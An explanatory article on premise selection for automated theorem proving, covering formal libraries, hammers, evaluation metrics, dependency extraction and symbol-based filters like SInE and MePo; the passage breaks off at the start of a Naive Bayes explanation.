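# What makes one mathematical result useful for proving another

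## Formal libraries and the problem of choosing premises

Premise selection is the task of predicting which results in a library of computer-checked mathematics will help to prove a new statement. Over about fifty years, mathematicians and computer scientists have written hundreds of thousands of theorems in languages that a computer can check. A new proof uses only a few of them, which a person or program has to find. The *target* is the statement to be proved. A *premise* is an earlier result or definition that a proof uses, or that someone offers to a program for use in a proof.

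### Proof assistants and their libraries

A proof assistant is a program that lets a person write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every step against fixed rules of logic. In Lean, one of the newer proof assistants, the user proves a theorem by typing commands called tactics. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes how each tactic either finishes the current goal or splits it into simpler goals, often with an earlier theorem as its argument. Once the program accepts the proof, the theorem joins the library and later proofs can cite it. The library keeps the proof as well as the statement, so a program can extract the premises the proof used, which are called the theorem's *recorded dependencies*.

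Much of the research on premise selection uses four libraries. The oldest belongs to Mizar, which Andrzej Trybulec first presented in Warsaw in 1973. Mizar is based on set theory, and Paulson (2026), in *Mizar*, stresses how close its language is to ordinary mathematical writing. The latest release listed on the Mizar home page is from May 2025. Alex, in the mailing-list thread *Size of Mizar/MML*, counted about 75,100 theorems and 14,100 definitions in the library.

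HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which allows statements about all functions or all sets as well as all numbers. It is relevant here mostly because of Flyspeck, the project in which Thomas Hales and his collaborators checked his proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. The Flyspeck benchmark in *Hammering towards QED*, a survey by Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, has 14,185 theorems.

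Isabelle dates from 1986 and also works mostly in higher-order logic. Eberl's *The Archive of Formal Proofs* puts its curated core at about 900,000 lines. Anyone can submit to the Archive of Formal Proofs itself, which is separate from the core. Its *Statistics* page showed 1,024 entries with about 325,400 lemmas in August 2026. Lean's main library, Mathlib, had 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions in June 2026, according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*.

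These counts are not directly comparable. Huch (2025) looked for a common way to count in the discussion *Size of lean/mathlib*, and the mathematician Floris van Doorn replied that the official Mathlib figure includes lemmas that Lean generates automatically. Many of the others are small facts that no textbook would state as theorems. By the figures above, the Archive has about one and a half times as many lemmas as Mathlib has theorems. In 2025 Eberl estimated that the Archive was two to three times the size of Mathlib, but that Lean was catching up fast.

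### Why a prover cannot take the whole library

A *prover* is any program that searches for proofs. Classical provers such as E and Vampire add the negation of the target to the premises, then combine formulas from this pool to derive consequences. They add the consequences to the pool and continue until they find a contradiction or run out of time. Extra premises don't invalidate any proof that exists without them, but in practice they give the prover too many combinations to search. Thirty premises make 435 pairs, and 40,898 premises make about 836 million, before any consequences are added. Provers have ways to skip pairs that cannot combine, but far too many remain.

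Blanchette and colleagues report a 2010 experiment in which the prover E attempted 1,000 random Mizar theorems, with the earlier library as premises for each. E proved 21 of them within 30 seconds. With the strictest setting of SInE, a filter that works outward from the target's symbols and favours rare ones, it proved 153. In another run that year, E received only each theorem's recorded dependencies and proved 31.5 per cent of 51,424 Mizar theorems, again within 30 seconds. The computers and samples differed, but hardly by enough to explain why this rate was fifteen times the 2.1 per cent E achieved with the whole earlier library.

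A language model is also limited by its context window, which holds a fixed amount of text. According to Lean's website, Mathlib has nearly two million lines. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2026) counts around 70,000 results that a proof of a typical target could cite. If each statement took fifty tokens (words or pieces of words), the statements alone would come to 3.5 million tokens, and the model would have to process them again for each new target. ReProver, which uses a language model to generate proof steps in Lean, therefore first retrieves a short list of premises and gives that list to the model.

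The program that makes the list is called a *selector*. It gives each pair of target and premise a number, the *relevance score*, and returns the premises with the highest scores.

### One theorem through a hammer

A hammer is a tool that lets the user of a proof assistant send a goal to outside provers with one command. It selects premises, translates them into a prover's language, and rebuilds the resulting proof inside the proof assistant. Isabelle's Sledgehammer came first, and developers later built hammers for HOL Light, Mizar and several other systems. Zhu and colleagues built the first general one for Lean.

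The Mizar theorem RELAT_1:8 is small enough to follow all the way. A relation R is a set of ordered pairs, dom R is the set of their first members, and rng R is the set of their second members. The theorem states that

R ∩ (dom R × rng R) = R.

Every pair in R already has its first member in dom R and its second in rng R, so the intersection removes nothing. The proof in the library is one line long and cites two earlier results:

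- RELAT_1:7: for every relation R, R ⊆ dom R × rng R.
- XBOOLE_1:28: if X ⊆ Y, then X ∩ Y = X.

*Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024) dates the first large experiments with learned selection to 2003, when a program named Mizar Proof Advisor learned from the Mizar library. The program described each theorem by its symbols, which for RELAT_1:8 are Relation, ∩, ×, dom, rng and the equals sign. It then used earlier proofs to estimate how often each premise had helped prove theorems with such symbols, and the prover received the thirty premises with the highest scores. RELAT_1:7 is easy to find because it shares most of RELAT_1:8's symbols. XBOOLE_1:28 mentions neither relations nor domains, so the selector can rank it highly only if earlier proofs about intersections cite it.

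**Translating.** Most classical provers work in first-order logic and have no notion of a Mizar type, so "R is a Relation" has to become an ordinary predicate. With the other 28 premises left out, the prover's problem looks like this:

1. relation(R) → subset(R, product(dom(R), rng(R)))
2. subset(X, Y) → intersection(X, Y) = X
3. relation(r)
4. intersection(r, product(dom(r), rng(r))) ≠ r

Lines 3 and 4 negate the target by assuming a relation r for which the equation fails. Lines 1 and 3 together imply subset(r, product(dom(r), rng(r))). From this and line 2, the prover derives the equation, which contradicts line 4.

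Translation is harder from Isabelle or HOL Light, where a function can be the argument of another function. The translator has to add an explicit symbol for "apply this function to that argument" and axioms that govern it. Types are also difficult to translate. Until 2011, Sledgehammer left out so much type information that provers sometimes returned proofs of goals that did not follow from the premises.

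Most users of proof assistants accept a theorem only once the assistant's own core has checked it, so a proof found by an outside prover has to be rebuilt. Some hammers replay the proof inference by inference, and others run it through a checker that is itself formally verified. The simplest method keeps only the names of the premises that the outside prover used and passes them to the assistant's own, weaker prover. For RELAT_1:8 this gives the single line "by RELAT_1:7, XBOOLE_1:28", which the weaker prover can handle because it has only two premises to consider. Blanchette and colleagues remark that outside provers then serve merely as "highly precise relevance filters", and they cite an evaluation in which Isabelle's methods rebuilt more than 99 per cent of the proofs. If the user keeps the new line, its premises become recorded dependencies, and the next selector will learn from them.

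### The problem stated exactly

Let t be the target and let A(t) be the set of *accessible* results, those that come before t in the library. In Lean, these are the results in imported files and those that stand earlier in the same file. A selector computes a score s(t, p) for every p in A(t) and returns S_k, the k premises with the highest scores. Blanchette and colleagues define the aim as a selection that gives provers a high chance of proving the target. For a given prover and time limit, the best selection is the subset S of A(t) that maximises

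P(the prover proves t from S within the limit).

In principle, one could find a set of premises that lets a prover prove the target by running the prover on every subset of the accessible results. But even 100 results have more than 10³⁰ subsets, so in practice every selector is a heuristic. *LeanSearch v2* (2026), a retrieval system for Mathlib, has a somewhat different goal, which is to recover all the library lemmas that the target's proof requires. The two goals can call for different premises when a target has more than one proof.

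Restricting premises to earlier results prevents circular proofs. RELAT_1:7 yields RELAT_1:8 in one step, as above, but RELAT_1:8 also yields RELAT_1:7 in one step, because an intersection is always a subset of each of its parts. If a selector could choose later results, it could offer each theorem as a premise for the other, and a prover would derive both without having independently proved either. RELAT_1:7 comes first in Mizar's order, so it can be used to prove RELAT_1:8, but RELAT_1:8 can't be used to prove it.

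The selector should also be trained only on proofs that come before the theorem it is working on. Otherwise the library will contain what Blanchette and colleagues call "proofs advised by their future cousins". The 2003 experiments went through Mizar in order, and the selector made its prediction for each theorem before learning from that theorem's proof. Recent benchmarks can automatically limit the candidates to results available before the theorem. *CSLibPremiseBench* (2026), which covers a Lean library of computer science, uses import statements and the order of the source text to decide which of its 1,875 candidate results can be used for each of its 801 targets.

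### Scoring a list of suggestions

Running a prover on every list takes time, so researchers often compare the list with the recorded dependencies instead. Write D for the set of recorded dependencies of the target. Then

Recall@k = |D ∩ S_k| / |D|, the share of the recorded dependencies that appear in the first k suggestions, and

Precision@k = |D ∩ S_k| / k, the share of the first k suggestions that are recorded dependencies.

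Neither measure depends on the order within the first k places, but normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does. A recorded dependency at rank i contributes 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 at the top rank and decreases down the list. The sum over the first k ranks is the list's gain, and nDCG@k is that gain divided by the gain of a perfect list, in which all the recorded dependencies come first.

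Suppose a target has four recorded dependencies, and a selector's list of ten includes only three of them, at ranks 1, 4 and 8.

| Rank k | Recorded dependency? | Gain at this rank | Recall@k | Precision@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.000 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | yes | 0.431 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 6 | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
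| 7 | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 8 | yes | 0.315 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 9 | no | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 10 | no | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Recall@10 is 3/4 and Precision@10 is 3/10. The gains add up to 1.746. A perfect list would have four hits at ranks 1 to 4, with gains of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.431 = 2.562, so nDCG@10 is 1.746/2.562, or 0.68. If the three hits were at ranks 8, 9 and 10, recall and precision would be unchanged, but nDCG would fall to 0.35.

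For hammers, Zhu and colleagues favour recall over precision, because an unnecessary premise only adds some search time, while a missing necessary one makes a proof impossible. They chose lists of at least 16 premises, and Recall@16 has become a common measure for Lean. On held-out Mathlib theorems, *DAPS* (2026), a selector that uses the network of dependencies in Mathlib, scores 11.41 percentage points higher on Recall@16 than the selector in Zhu's hammer, which means it finds roughly one more recorded dependency in every nine. *LeanSearch v2* uses a variant of Recall@16 that counts how many groups of premises the list hits, on 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib.

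All these measures treat the stored proof as the only correct answer, so a premise that would have led to a different and perhaps shorter proof counts as wrong. A good score is therefore only indirect evidence of *usefulness*, meaning how much a premise raises a given prover's chance of success. The first thing to find out about any selector is which features of a target and a premise predict usefulness, such as the symbols they share or the number of earlier proofs that cite the premise.

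If either RELAT_1:7 or RELAT_1:8 were false, the other would be too, so someone who had checked neither and came to doubt one should also doubt the other. A selector trained on stored proofs may well give that pair a high relevance score. It is much less clear whether relevance scores in general measure this kind of dependence between statements whose truth the reasoner has not yet worked out.

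## Results that are used, needed or useful in a proof

A recorded dependency shows only that one proof used a premise, not that the theorem needs the premise or that a prover would do better with it. These three relations can differ even when there are only four premises.

### Five relations between a premise and a target

As before, t is the target and A(t) is the set of accessible results. A set S of accessible results is *sufficient* if t follows from S. A premise p can then stand in five relations to t:

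- *Used*: p occurs in the proof of t that the library stores.
- *In a sufficient set*: some sufficient set contains p.
- *In a minimal set*: p belongs to a sufficient set that ceases to suffice if it loses any one of its members.
- *Necessary*: every sufficient set contains p.
- *Useful*: p raises the chance that a given prover, with given resources and other premises, proves t.

If t follows from a set S, it also follows from S with any other result added. So once t has one proof, every accessible result belongs to some sufficient set, and requiring membership in such a set doesn't rule out any of them. Minimal sufficient sets leave out these unneeded additions. A result p is necessary exactly when t doesn't follow from all the other accessible results together, because then no smaller set without p can suffice either.

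Usefulness is a difference between two probabilities. Let S now be the premises that the prover already has. Then

U(p | S) = P(the prover proves t from S ∪ {p} within the limit) − P(the prover proves t from S within the limit).

The difference can be negative, because an extra premise gives the prover more to search through. A deterministic prover with fixed settings either proves a given target or fails, so any estimate for such a prover has to average over many targets or settings.

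Suppose that t follows from A and B together, or from C alone, and that a fourth result D is irrelevant to t. The library stores the proof from A and B. Ten of the sixteen subsets of these four premises are sufficient to prove t: the eight that contain C, and also {A, B} and {A, B, D}. The only minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C}. Suppose also that a prover succeeds nine times in ten if it has both A and B, six times in ten if it has C but not both A and B, and never from an insufficient set.

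| Premise | Used | In a sufficient set | In a minimal set | Necessary | Usefulness with no other premise | Usefulness if the prover has A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | – |
| B | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | +0.90 |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| D | no | yes | no | no | 0 | 0 |

No premise is necessary, since neither proof uses the other's premises. C is the most useful result to a prover that has nothing yet, but the stored proof doesn't contain it. B is useless alone, but more useful than C to a prover that already has A. In *ATPboost*, Piotrowski and Urban (2018) give a similar example of a target with one proof from two premises and another from three, and they say this situation is frequent. They point out that "useful" and "superfluous" properly describe sets of premises, so a label on a single premise is only an approximation.

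In a real library, no theorem with a proof is logically necessary for a later theorem, because a proof that cites it could instead use the premises from which it was proved. The stored proof of RELAT_1:8 cites RELAT_1:7, for example, but a longer proof could start from the definitions of relation, domain, range and product. Only axioms and definitions can be logically necessary. When people say that a proof needs a lemma, they usually mean that a particular written proof would fail without it, or that a particular checker or prover could not fill the gap.

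### The proof matrix

Alama, Heskes and colleagues (2011), in *Premise Selection for Mathematics by Corpus Analysis and Kernel Methods*, turned the relation "used" into data for training selectors. Their *proof matrix* has an entry for each pair of a target t and a premise p:

μ(t, p) = 1 if the library's proof of t uses p, and 0 otherwise.

This matrix is the dependency graph written as a table, with a 1 for every arrow. In the example above, the row for t is 1, 1, 0, 0. The selector has a separate scoring function for each premise, and training penalises the squared difference between that function's values on known theorems and the matrix entries. A score of 1 for C is therefore penalised as much as a score of 1 for D, although C proves the target and D is irrelevant.

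Alama and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix holds one proof per theorem. They defend this by saying that the textbooks students learn from also usually give one proof, which the author chose for its simplicity or clarity. But they also note that mathematicians form a stock of alternative proofs after learning this way. The matrix lacks these unless someone finds and adds them.

### Taking premises away until Mizar rejects the proof

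Filling in the matrix requires knowing what each proof uses. This is difficult in Mizar because the checker supplies many steps itself. Suppose a theorem applies a function defined on integers to a natural number. The theorem makes sense only because every natural number is an integer, but the proof need not mention this fact. An outside prover must be given it as an explicit premise, and without it may even establish that the theorem doesn't follow from the other premises.

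Alama, Mamane and Urban (2011), in *Dependencies in Formal Mathematics*, found these hidden premises by brute force. Each Mizar file, or article, begins with an *environment*, a list of the material that it imports. The environment usually contains far more than the article needs, since one definition from another article brings in all the definitions there. Their method finds out what each theorem needs in three steps:

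1. It rewrites the article so that unrelated things no longer share a line. If one block defines both f and g, a theorem about f will seem to depend on g as well, so the block has to be split. The same goes for lines that declare several variables, because a variable for cardinal numbers could otherwise make a theorem about functions depend on the theory of cardinals. Steps that rely silently on the line above get an explicit reference.
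2. It puts each theorem or definition into a tiny article of its own, with the original environment and the earlier items available.
3. For each kind of imported item, it removes part of the list and runs Mizar again. A binary search finds how much can go before Mizar rejects the article.

Removing unneeded items can take several hours for a single article of the original Mizar library. The remaining set is minimal relative to Mizar's checker, which will reject the theorem if any item in the set is removed. A stronger checker might accept the theorem with fewer items.

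The method also considers only the proof that the author wrote. If that proof cites A and B by name, it fails when either is missing, even if C is available, so the method will keep A and B and discard C. Alama (2011), in *mizar-items*, calls this an "intensional" approach, an account of why one specific proof succeeds. He describes the "extensional" problem, which concerns all possible proofs of a theorem, as the long-run goal, but the data consist of particular proofs.

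For Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, Alama and colleagues used a faster method, recording references as the program processed each proof. This raises a different difficulty, because a Coq command can list several things to try. In their example, a command mentions the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, the Feit–Thompson theorem and an automatic search, but the finished proof may contain one of the two theorems or neither. Anything in the text that the finished proof leaves out is unnecessary for studying the logic, but may still be needed to recompile the file.

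Alama and colleagues produced the training data for the proof matrix by applying the brute-force method to 33 Mizar articles with 2,078 theorems. The table gives averages per theorem for four of these articles and for the whole set. The heuristic estimate comes from an older method, which starts with the results the proof cites and keeps adding background facts about the symbols until there are no more to add.

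| Article | Theorems | Different results cited | Minimised dependencies | Heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAT_1 (relations) | 184 | 2.2 | 20.0 | 27.3 |
| FUNCT_2 (functions between sets) | 124 | 2.5 | 30.8 | 92.5 |
| TMAP_1 (continuous maps) | 141 | 4.5 | 47.0 | 140.0 |
| YELLOW_6 (convergence) | 44 | 6.4 | 50.3 | 173.5 |
| All 33 articles | 2,078 | 3.8 | 31.5 | 74 |

The average proof cites about four different results and needs about 32, so roughly seven in eight of its minimal dependencies are implicit. RELAT_1:8 has two citations, which is typical of its article, where the average theorem cites 2.2 results but has 20 dependencies. All these numbers are small compared with the 1,976.5 premises available for the average theorem. The heuristic overestimates by less than a tenth in the first of the 33 articles, but by a factor of more than three in YELLOW_6. The prover Vampire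 also proves somewhat more of the theorems with the shorter lists.

A long list of dependencies may contain little mathematics. In *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2012) give the example of a HOL Light theorem that two real numbers are equal exactly when their inverses are equal (this includes 0, whose inverse HOL Light sets to 0). Their system records seven dependencies for it. Three are the definitions of "and", "for all" and "implies", and another is the fact that "true" is true. Only one, that the inverse of the inverse of x is x, has nontrivial content for a first-order prover. Kaliszyk and Urban therefore keep a list of trivial facts and filter them out before giving the problem to a prover.

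### What Lean records

Lean turns every tactic proof into a *proof term*, an expression that spells out each step in full. Any named declaration that appears in this term counts as a premise. A declaration may be a theorem, a definition or another item, such as Lean's rule for adding natural numbers. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted the whole graph from the February 2026 version of the library. It has 308,129 declarations and 8,436,366 arrows, or about 27 premises per declaration.

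People wrote only a minority of these references. For example, the proof that a + 0 = a cites one earlier result, but Lean must also work out which addition the plus sign stands for and what kind of zero is meant, and it inserts a reference for each. Li and colleagues count 6,257,832 such inserted references, 74.2 per cent of the total. The other 2,178,534 come to about seven per declaration. The share of hidden premises is therefore large in Lean as well as in Mizar, although the two counts rest on different definitions. These inserted references also affect any measure of importance that counts citations, since the most referenced declaration in Mathlib is the one that interprets numerals.

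A second division separates statements from proofs. Of all the arrows, 8.1 per cent lead to something that occurs only in the theorem's statement, 43.9 per cent to something only in its proof, and 48.0 per cent to something in both. Li and colleagues conclude from the first two figures that the process of proving shapes the graph more than the content of the theorems does. The third figure weakens this conclusion, because it brings the share of arrows that lead to something in the statement to 56.1 per cent. Those arrows matter little for premise selection, since whoever writes down the target has already supplied what they lead to. The 43.9 per cent that arise only from proofs, about twelve per declaration, include the premises that someone had to find, but also routine material, because Lean inserts references into proofs as well as statements.

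Two small theorems about natural numbers show how recorded premises mix mathematical results with facts about notation and equality. The first is that no number is less than itself. Its author cited one result, that n + 1 ≤ n is impossible, and Lean recorded two more premises, the notation "<" and the rule that gives "<" its meaning for natural numbers. The second is that a + (b + c) = b + (a + c). Only two of its eight recorded premises are mathematical in the ordinary sense, the commutativity and associativity of addition. Of the other six, three concern equality and three concern the plus sign. A companion theorem, (a + b) + c = (a + c) + b, has the same eight premises, so the recorded premises alone cannot distinguish the two theorems.

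Mathematicians who plan a large project in Lean often make a dependency graph of their own, called a *blueprint*. They write the statements in ordinary mathematical prose and mark by hand which ones use which, and a tool by Patrick Massot draws the graph. Li and colleagues compare a blueprint for some basic lemmas about lists with the compiler's graph. The compiler's graph has seven nodes to the blueprint's four, and the extra nodes include the principle of recursion on lists and the definition of addition. Lean's version of the proof refers to these, though hardly anyone planning the proof would list them as ideas it depends on.

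The blueprint is closer to what a person would look up, while the compiler's graph is closer to what a prover needs if it has no background knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that training data for AI systems should mark which references are explicit, because these come closer to the dependencies people intended. Explicit references omit most of the routine material, but they can also omit results that a proof uses. For example, the tactic simp simplifies a goal with any suitable results from a large collection, and the author doesn't have to name them. Mathlib tags 40,223 declarations for this collection, and simp accounts for about one in nine tactic calls.

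### Many proofs of the same theorem

Researchers have mostly relied on automated provers to find a second proof of a theorem, which none of these refinements adds. Piotrowski and Urban's system, ATPboost, alternates between proving and learning. Its selector ranks the accessible premises for each theorem, and the prover E tries to prove the theorem from the top one, two, four, and so on up to 512 premises. When E succeeds, the system reruns it with only the premises used in the proof, and repeats this until the list stops shrinking. If one known proof of a theorem uses all the premises of another plus some extra ones, the system discards the proof with the extra premises. The selector then learns from the updated collection of proofs, and the cycle repeats.

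*Stateful Premise Selection by Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) used ATPboost to collect as many proofs as possible for the same 2,078 Mizar theorems. The prover E found 24,087 different proofs for 1,469 of them, an average of 16.4 per theorem. Some theorems had only one proof, and one had 265. Each proof used between 1 and 50 premises.

The pattern holds across the whole library. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023), in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, gathered 621,642 different sets of premises for 41,504 Mizar theorems, an average of about fifteen per theorem. These counts are lower bounds, because further searching could find more. They also depend on the prover used, since a theorem with only one known proof may just be hard for the prover E.

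Some differences between proofs of the same theorem are shallow. Kaliszyk and Urban found that provers sometimes revealed duplicates in the Flyspeck library. If a library holds the same lemma under two names, any proof that uses one copy could use the other instead, so neither copy is necessary. But they also found proofs that rest on quite different ideas from the stored ones, and some that are simpler. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a language model proved 341 theorems in Isabelle about seL4, the core of an operating system, and 93.55 per cent of its proofs differed from the human ones. That figure compares whole proofs, though, and proofs with different text can use the same lemmas.

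This makes a 1 in the proof matrix stronger evidence than a 0, because a 1 means that the premise was used in a proof that a checker accepted, while a 0 means only that it wasn't used in the proof that happened to be stored. Some selectors, such as those that copy the premises of similar theorems, learn mainly from the 1s, so misleading 0s affect them less. A selector that learns to tell good pairs from bad ones needs examples of both, and if it takes C as a bad example, it learns something false. Piotrowski and Urban call such a pair a *false negative*.

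Their remedy is to let the prover test the selector's suggestions. If the selector ranks C highly, E can try to use C before the system treats the ranking as a mistake. They tried this on 1,342 Mizar theorems, starting with no proofs. With premises in random order, E proved 335 theorems. After repeated rounds of learning, a selector that took its good examples from every known proof raised the total to 1,068. The best version, which also learned from premises it had wrongly ranked high, reached 1,150.

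A version that learned only from short proofs, meaning those with the fewest premises or one more than that, did about as well as the best version. For the target that follows from A and B together or from C alone, this rule would keep both proofs. For a theorem with dozens of proofs, it would discard most of them. Piotrowski and Urban conclude that taking good examples from too many proofs does harm. This is probably because a long, roundabout proof marks as relevant many premises that a prover would do better without.

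Jakubův and colleagues report that premise selectors usually do better when trained on the premises that automated provers used than on those in human proofs. But provers had failed on more than a quarter of the library. For those theorems, the researchers had provers prove the individual steps of the human proof, then combined the premises from the steps that succeeded. This added 16,651 training examples, many from the theorems that are hardest to prove automatically.

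The shortest proof may not always be the best example for a program to learn from. *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025), which studies how programs should learn from several proofs of one theorem, traces the preference for short proofs to experiments by Kuehlwein and Urban in 2013. Their selectors did best when they learned from the single shortest proof of each theorem. Zombori and colleagues later identified cases in which the shortest proof is too specific to its theorem to help with related ones. For example, if C is merely a stronger version of t, the proof from C is the shortest possible, but A and B may be the premises that help prove the next theorem.

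## Shared symbols and other features of the statements

The simplest sign that a premise may help to prove a target is that the two statements share symbols. Proofs about prime numbers, for example, mostly cite other results about prime numbers. A program can look for shared symbols even in a library that contains no proofs. Rare symbols are better evidence than common ones, because two statements that contain "prime" are probably about the same subject, while two that contain the equals sign may be unrelated.

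Meng and Paulson (2007), in *Lightweight Relevance Filtering for Machine-Generated Resolution Problems*, used 285 problems from Isabelle to test filters based on this idea. Without a filter, provers seldom solved more than 60 per cent of the problems in 50 seconds.

An obvious filter selects every result that shares a symbol with the target, then every result that shares a symbol with one of those, and so on. Meng and Paulson found that this selects far too many results. The two best-known filters, SInE and their own MePo, also follow chains of shared symbols, but with stricter rules for what counts as a link.

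### SInE and MePo on a small library

SInE is the work of Kryštof Hoder. It first counts how many results in the library contain each symbol. A symbol *triggers* a result if it occurs in the result and no other symbol there is rarer. SInE then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the symbols of the target.
2. Select every result that one of these symbols triggers.
3. Add the symbols of the selected results, and repeat step 2 until nothing new appears or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

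The idea is that a result is mostly about its rarest symbol. For instance, a definition usually explains a new symbol using older, more common ones.

MePo gives each result a score instead. It keeps a set of relevant symbols, which at first are those of the target. The score of a result is

m / (m + i),

where m is the total weight of its relevant symbols and i is the number of its other symbols. A symbol that occurs f times in the library has weight 1 + 2/ln(f + 1), so rare symbols weigh more. MePo selects the results whose score exceeds a pass mark, adds their symbols to the relevant ones, and scores the remaining results again. After each round the pass mark p rises to p + (1 − p)/c, where c is a constant, so results have to score higher the further MePo gets from the target.

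The target in this example is the theorem RELAT_1:8 from the first section, R ∩ (dom R × rng R) = R. Its symbols are Relation, ∩, ×, dom, rng and =. The example uses invented frequencies for the library's symbols: 5,000 for =, 4,000 for ∈, 2,000 for ⊆, 1,500 for 0, 900 for +, 800 for ∩, 600 for Relation, 400 for dom, 300 for ×, 250 for rng, and 120 for ⁻¹ (the inverse of a relation). MePo starts with a pass mark of 0.75, and c is 2. The table tracks six results.

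| Result | Rarest symbol | SInE selects it | MePo score in round 1 | MePo score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAT_1:7: for every relation R, R ⊆ dom R × rng R | rng | in round 1 | 0.84 | already selected |
| XBOOLE_1:28: if X ⊆ Y, then X ∩ Y = X | ∩ | in round 1 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| X ∩ Y = Y ∩ X | ∩ | in round 1 | 1.00 | already selected |
| For every relation R, dom(R⁻¹) = rng R | ⁻¹ | never | 0.84 | already selected |
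| X ⊆ Y if and only if every x ∈ X has x ∈ Y | ⊆ | in round 2 | 0 | 0.56 |
| n + 0 = n | + | never | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Both filters find the two premises of the stored proof. SInE selects them in one round. MePo at first rejects XBOOLE_1:28 because ⊆ does not occur in the target. But it selects RELAT_1:7, and this makes ⊆ relevant, so in round 2 XBOOLE_1:28 has a perfect score and passes the new threshold of 0.875. The definition of ⊆ scores too low in that round, and nothing passes in later rounds.

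The result about the inverse of a relation shares four symbols with the target, which is enough for MePo to select it. SInE does not select it because its rarest symbol is ⁻¹, and no selected result contains that symbol.

*Premise Selection for Lean 4* (Geesing, 2023) describes several differences between Isabelle's current version of MePo and the original. The current version limits how many results with imperfect scores can enter in each round, and it gives weights to the irrelevant symbols as well. It also treats the file a result comes from as another symbol, so fewer results get a perfect score.

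### Where shared symbols mislead

A rare symbol can give an irrelevant result a high score. In one of Geesing's examples, the target statement is that adding one to every number in a list and then reversing the list gives the same outcome as reversing first. The function that adds one, inc, is rare in the imagined library, so the fact that n < inc n scores about 0.8, although it is useless here. A fact about reversing an empty list, which Geesing thinks might be useful, scores only slightly higher, at 0.84.

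If all the symbols of the target are common, MePo has the opposite problem, because hundreds of results get similar scores and it cannot tell them apart. It can also miss a premise whose statement is full of symbols that the target lacks. Blanchette, Greenaway and colleagues, in *A Learning-Based Fact Selector for Isabelle/HOL*, give an example from Paulson's verification of cryptographic protocols. The target is

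used [] ⊆ used evs,

which says that whatever counts as used before any event also counts as used after the events evs. A straightforward proof needs four lemmas. One of them says what "used []" is, and it does so with three symbols that do not appear in the target. MePo ranks this lemma 3,742nd, so no prover ever receives it, and Sledgehammer fails. A person would look it up first, because it is the lemma that explains the left-hand side.

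MaSh, the learning selector that Blanchette, Greenaway and colleagues built for Isabelle, puts all four lemmas among its first 35 suggestions.

### Richer descriptions of a statement

A set of symbols indicates what a statement is about but not how they are arranged. Selectors therefore often use other *features*, which are properties a program can read off or compute from a statement. The table shows the main kinds, using the statement x + 1 > x about natural numbers as an example.

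| Feature | In x + 1 > x | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | >, +, 1 | the subject |
| Subterms | "number + 1" | what a function is applied to |
| Paths through the formula tree | from > to + to 1 | which symbol stands inside which, even if the rest of the term differs |
| Types | natural number | the kind of object |
| Anti-unification patterns | "something + 1", which also fits (a · b) + 1 | the shape that two terms have in common |
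| Truth in small models | false in arithmetic modulo 5 | meaning, however the statement is worded |

The subterm in the table is "number + 1" because many selectors replace each variable by its type. Otherwise x + 1 and n + 1 would be different features, even though the choice of letter doesn't matter. Types also help determine which results apply. According to the survey by Blanchette and colleagues, Isabelle's MePo selects lemmas about lists of any kind when the target concerns lists of integers, but it ignores lemmas about lists of integers when the target concerns lists of any kind, because they would be too specific to use.

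Anti-unification compares two terms and finds the most specific pattern that fits both. The selector can use this pattern to detect that two theorems have the same form even when their subterms differ.

Truth in small models is the only feature in the table that depends on what the statement means. The program evaluates each statement in a collection of finite structures and records in which of them it is true. In arithmetic modulo 5, with the order 0 < 1 < 2 < 3 < 4, the statement that x + 1 > x for every x is false, because 4 + 1 = 0. Its negation, that x + 1 > x fails for some x, is therefore true. The two statements have almost the same symbols, so selectors that use only symbols can hardly distinguish them.

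A system called SRASS selects premises with such models directly. It looks for a structure in which the target fails, selects a result that rules this structure out, and repeats. For x + 1 > x, arithmetic modulo 5 is one such structure. The commutativity of addition holds in it, so it does not rule the structure out. The rule that a < b implies a + c < b + c does rule it out, since 0 < 1 but 0 + 4 is greater than 1 + 4. SRASS could therefore select this rule, which is a natural premise for the target. Other features can be computed in time proportional to the length of the statement, but finding a varied set of models takes a lot of computation. According to the survey, the main hammers have avoided this feature for that reason.

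Another way to capture meaning is to group symbols that tend to occur in the same statements, much as a search engine can relate "car" to "vehicle". The selector APRILS compares statements by these groups, so a premise can score well even if it shares no symbols with the target.

More detailed features often occur in too few statements to provide much data. Blanchette and Kühlwein, in *A Survey of Axiom Selection as a Machine Learning Problem*, counted features in 165,964 facts from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and found 20,461 different symbols. Adding small subterms and basic types brought the number of features to 328,361, but only 3.37 per cent of these occurred in more than 50 facts. If two statements share a very rare feature, one is quite likely to depend on the other. But many subterms occur in only one statement, so they can never match anything.

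### Learning which symbols go with which premise

Meng and Paulson also tested a filter that ignored symbols. They collected every formula that had appeared in a successful proof of any test problem and removed all others from the unsolved problems. The success rate rose from about 60 to 80 per cent. They did not build this into Isabelle, because whether a proof succeeded would then depend on which proofs the user had tried before, making the tool hard to predict. Learned selectors also depend on history, but they use earlier proofs more specifically, to estimate which premises help with which features of a target.

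Naive Bayes is the simplest of these methods. Let θ be the statement that the target's proof uses premise p, and let f₁, …, fₙ be the features of the target. By Bayes's theorem,

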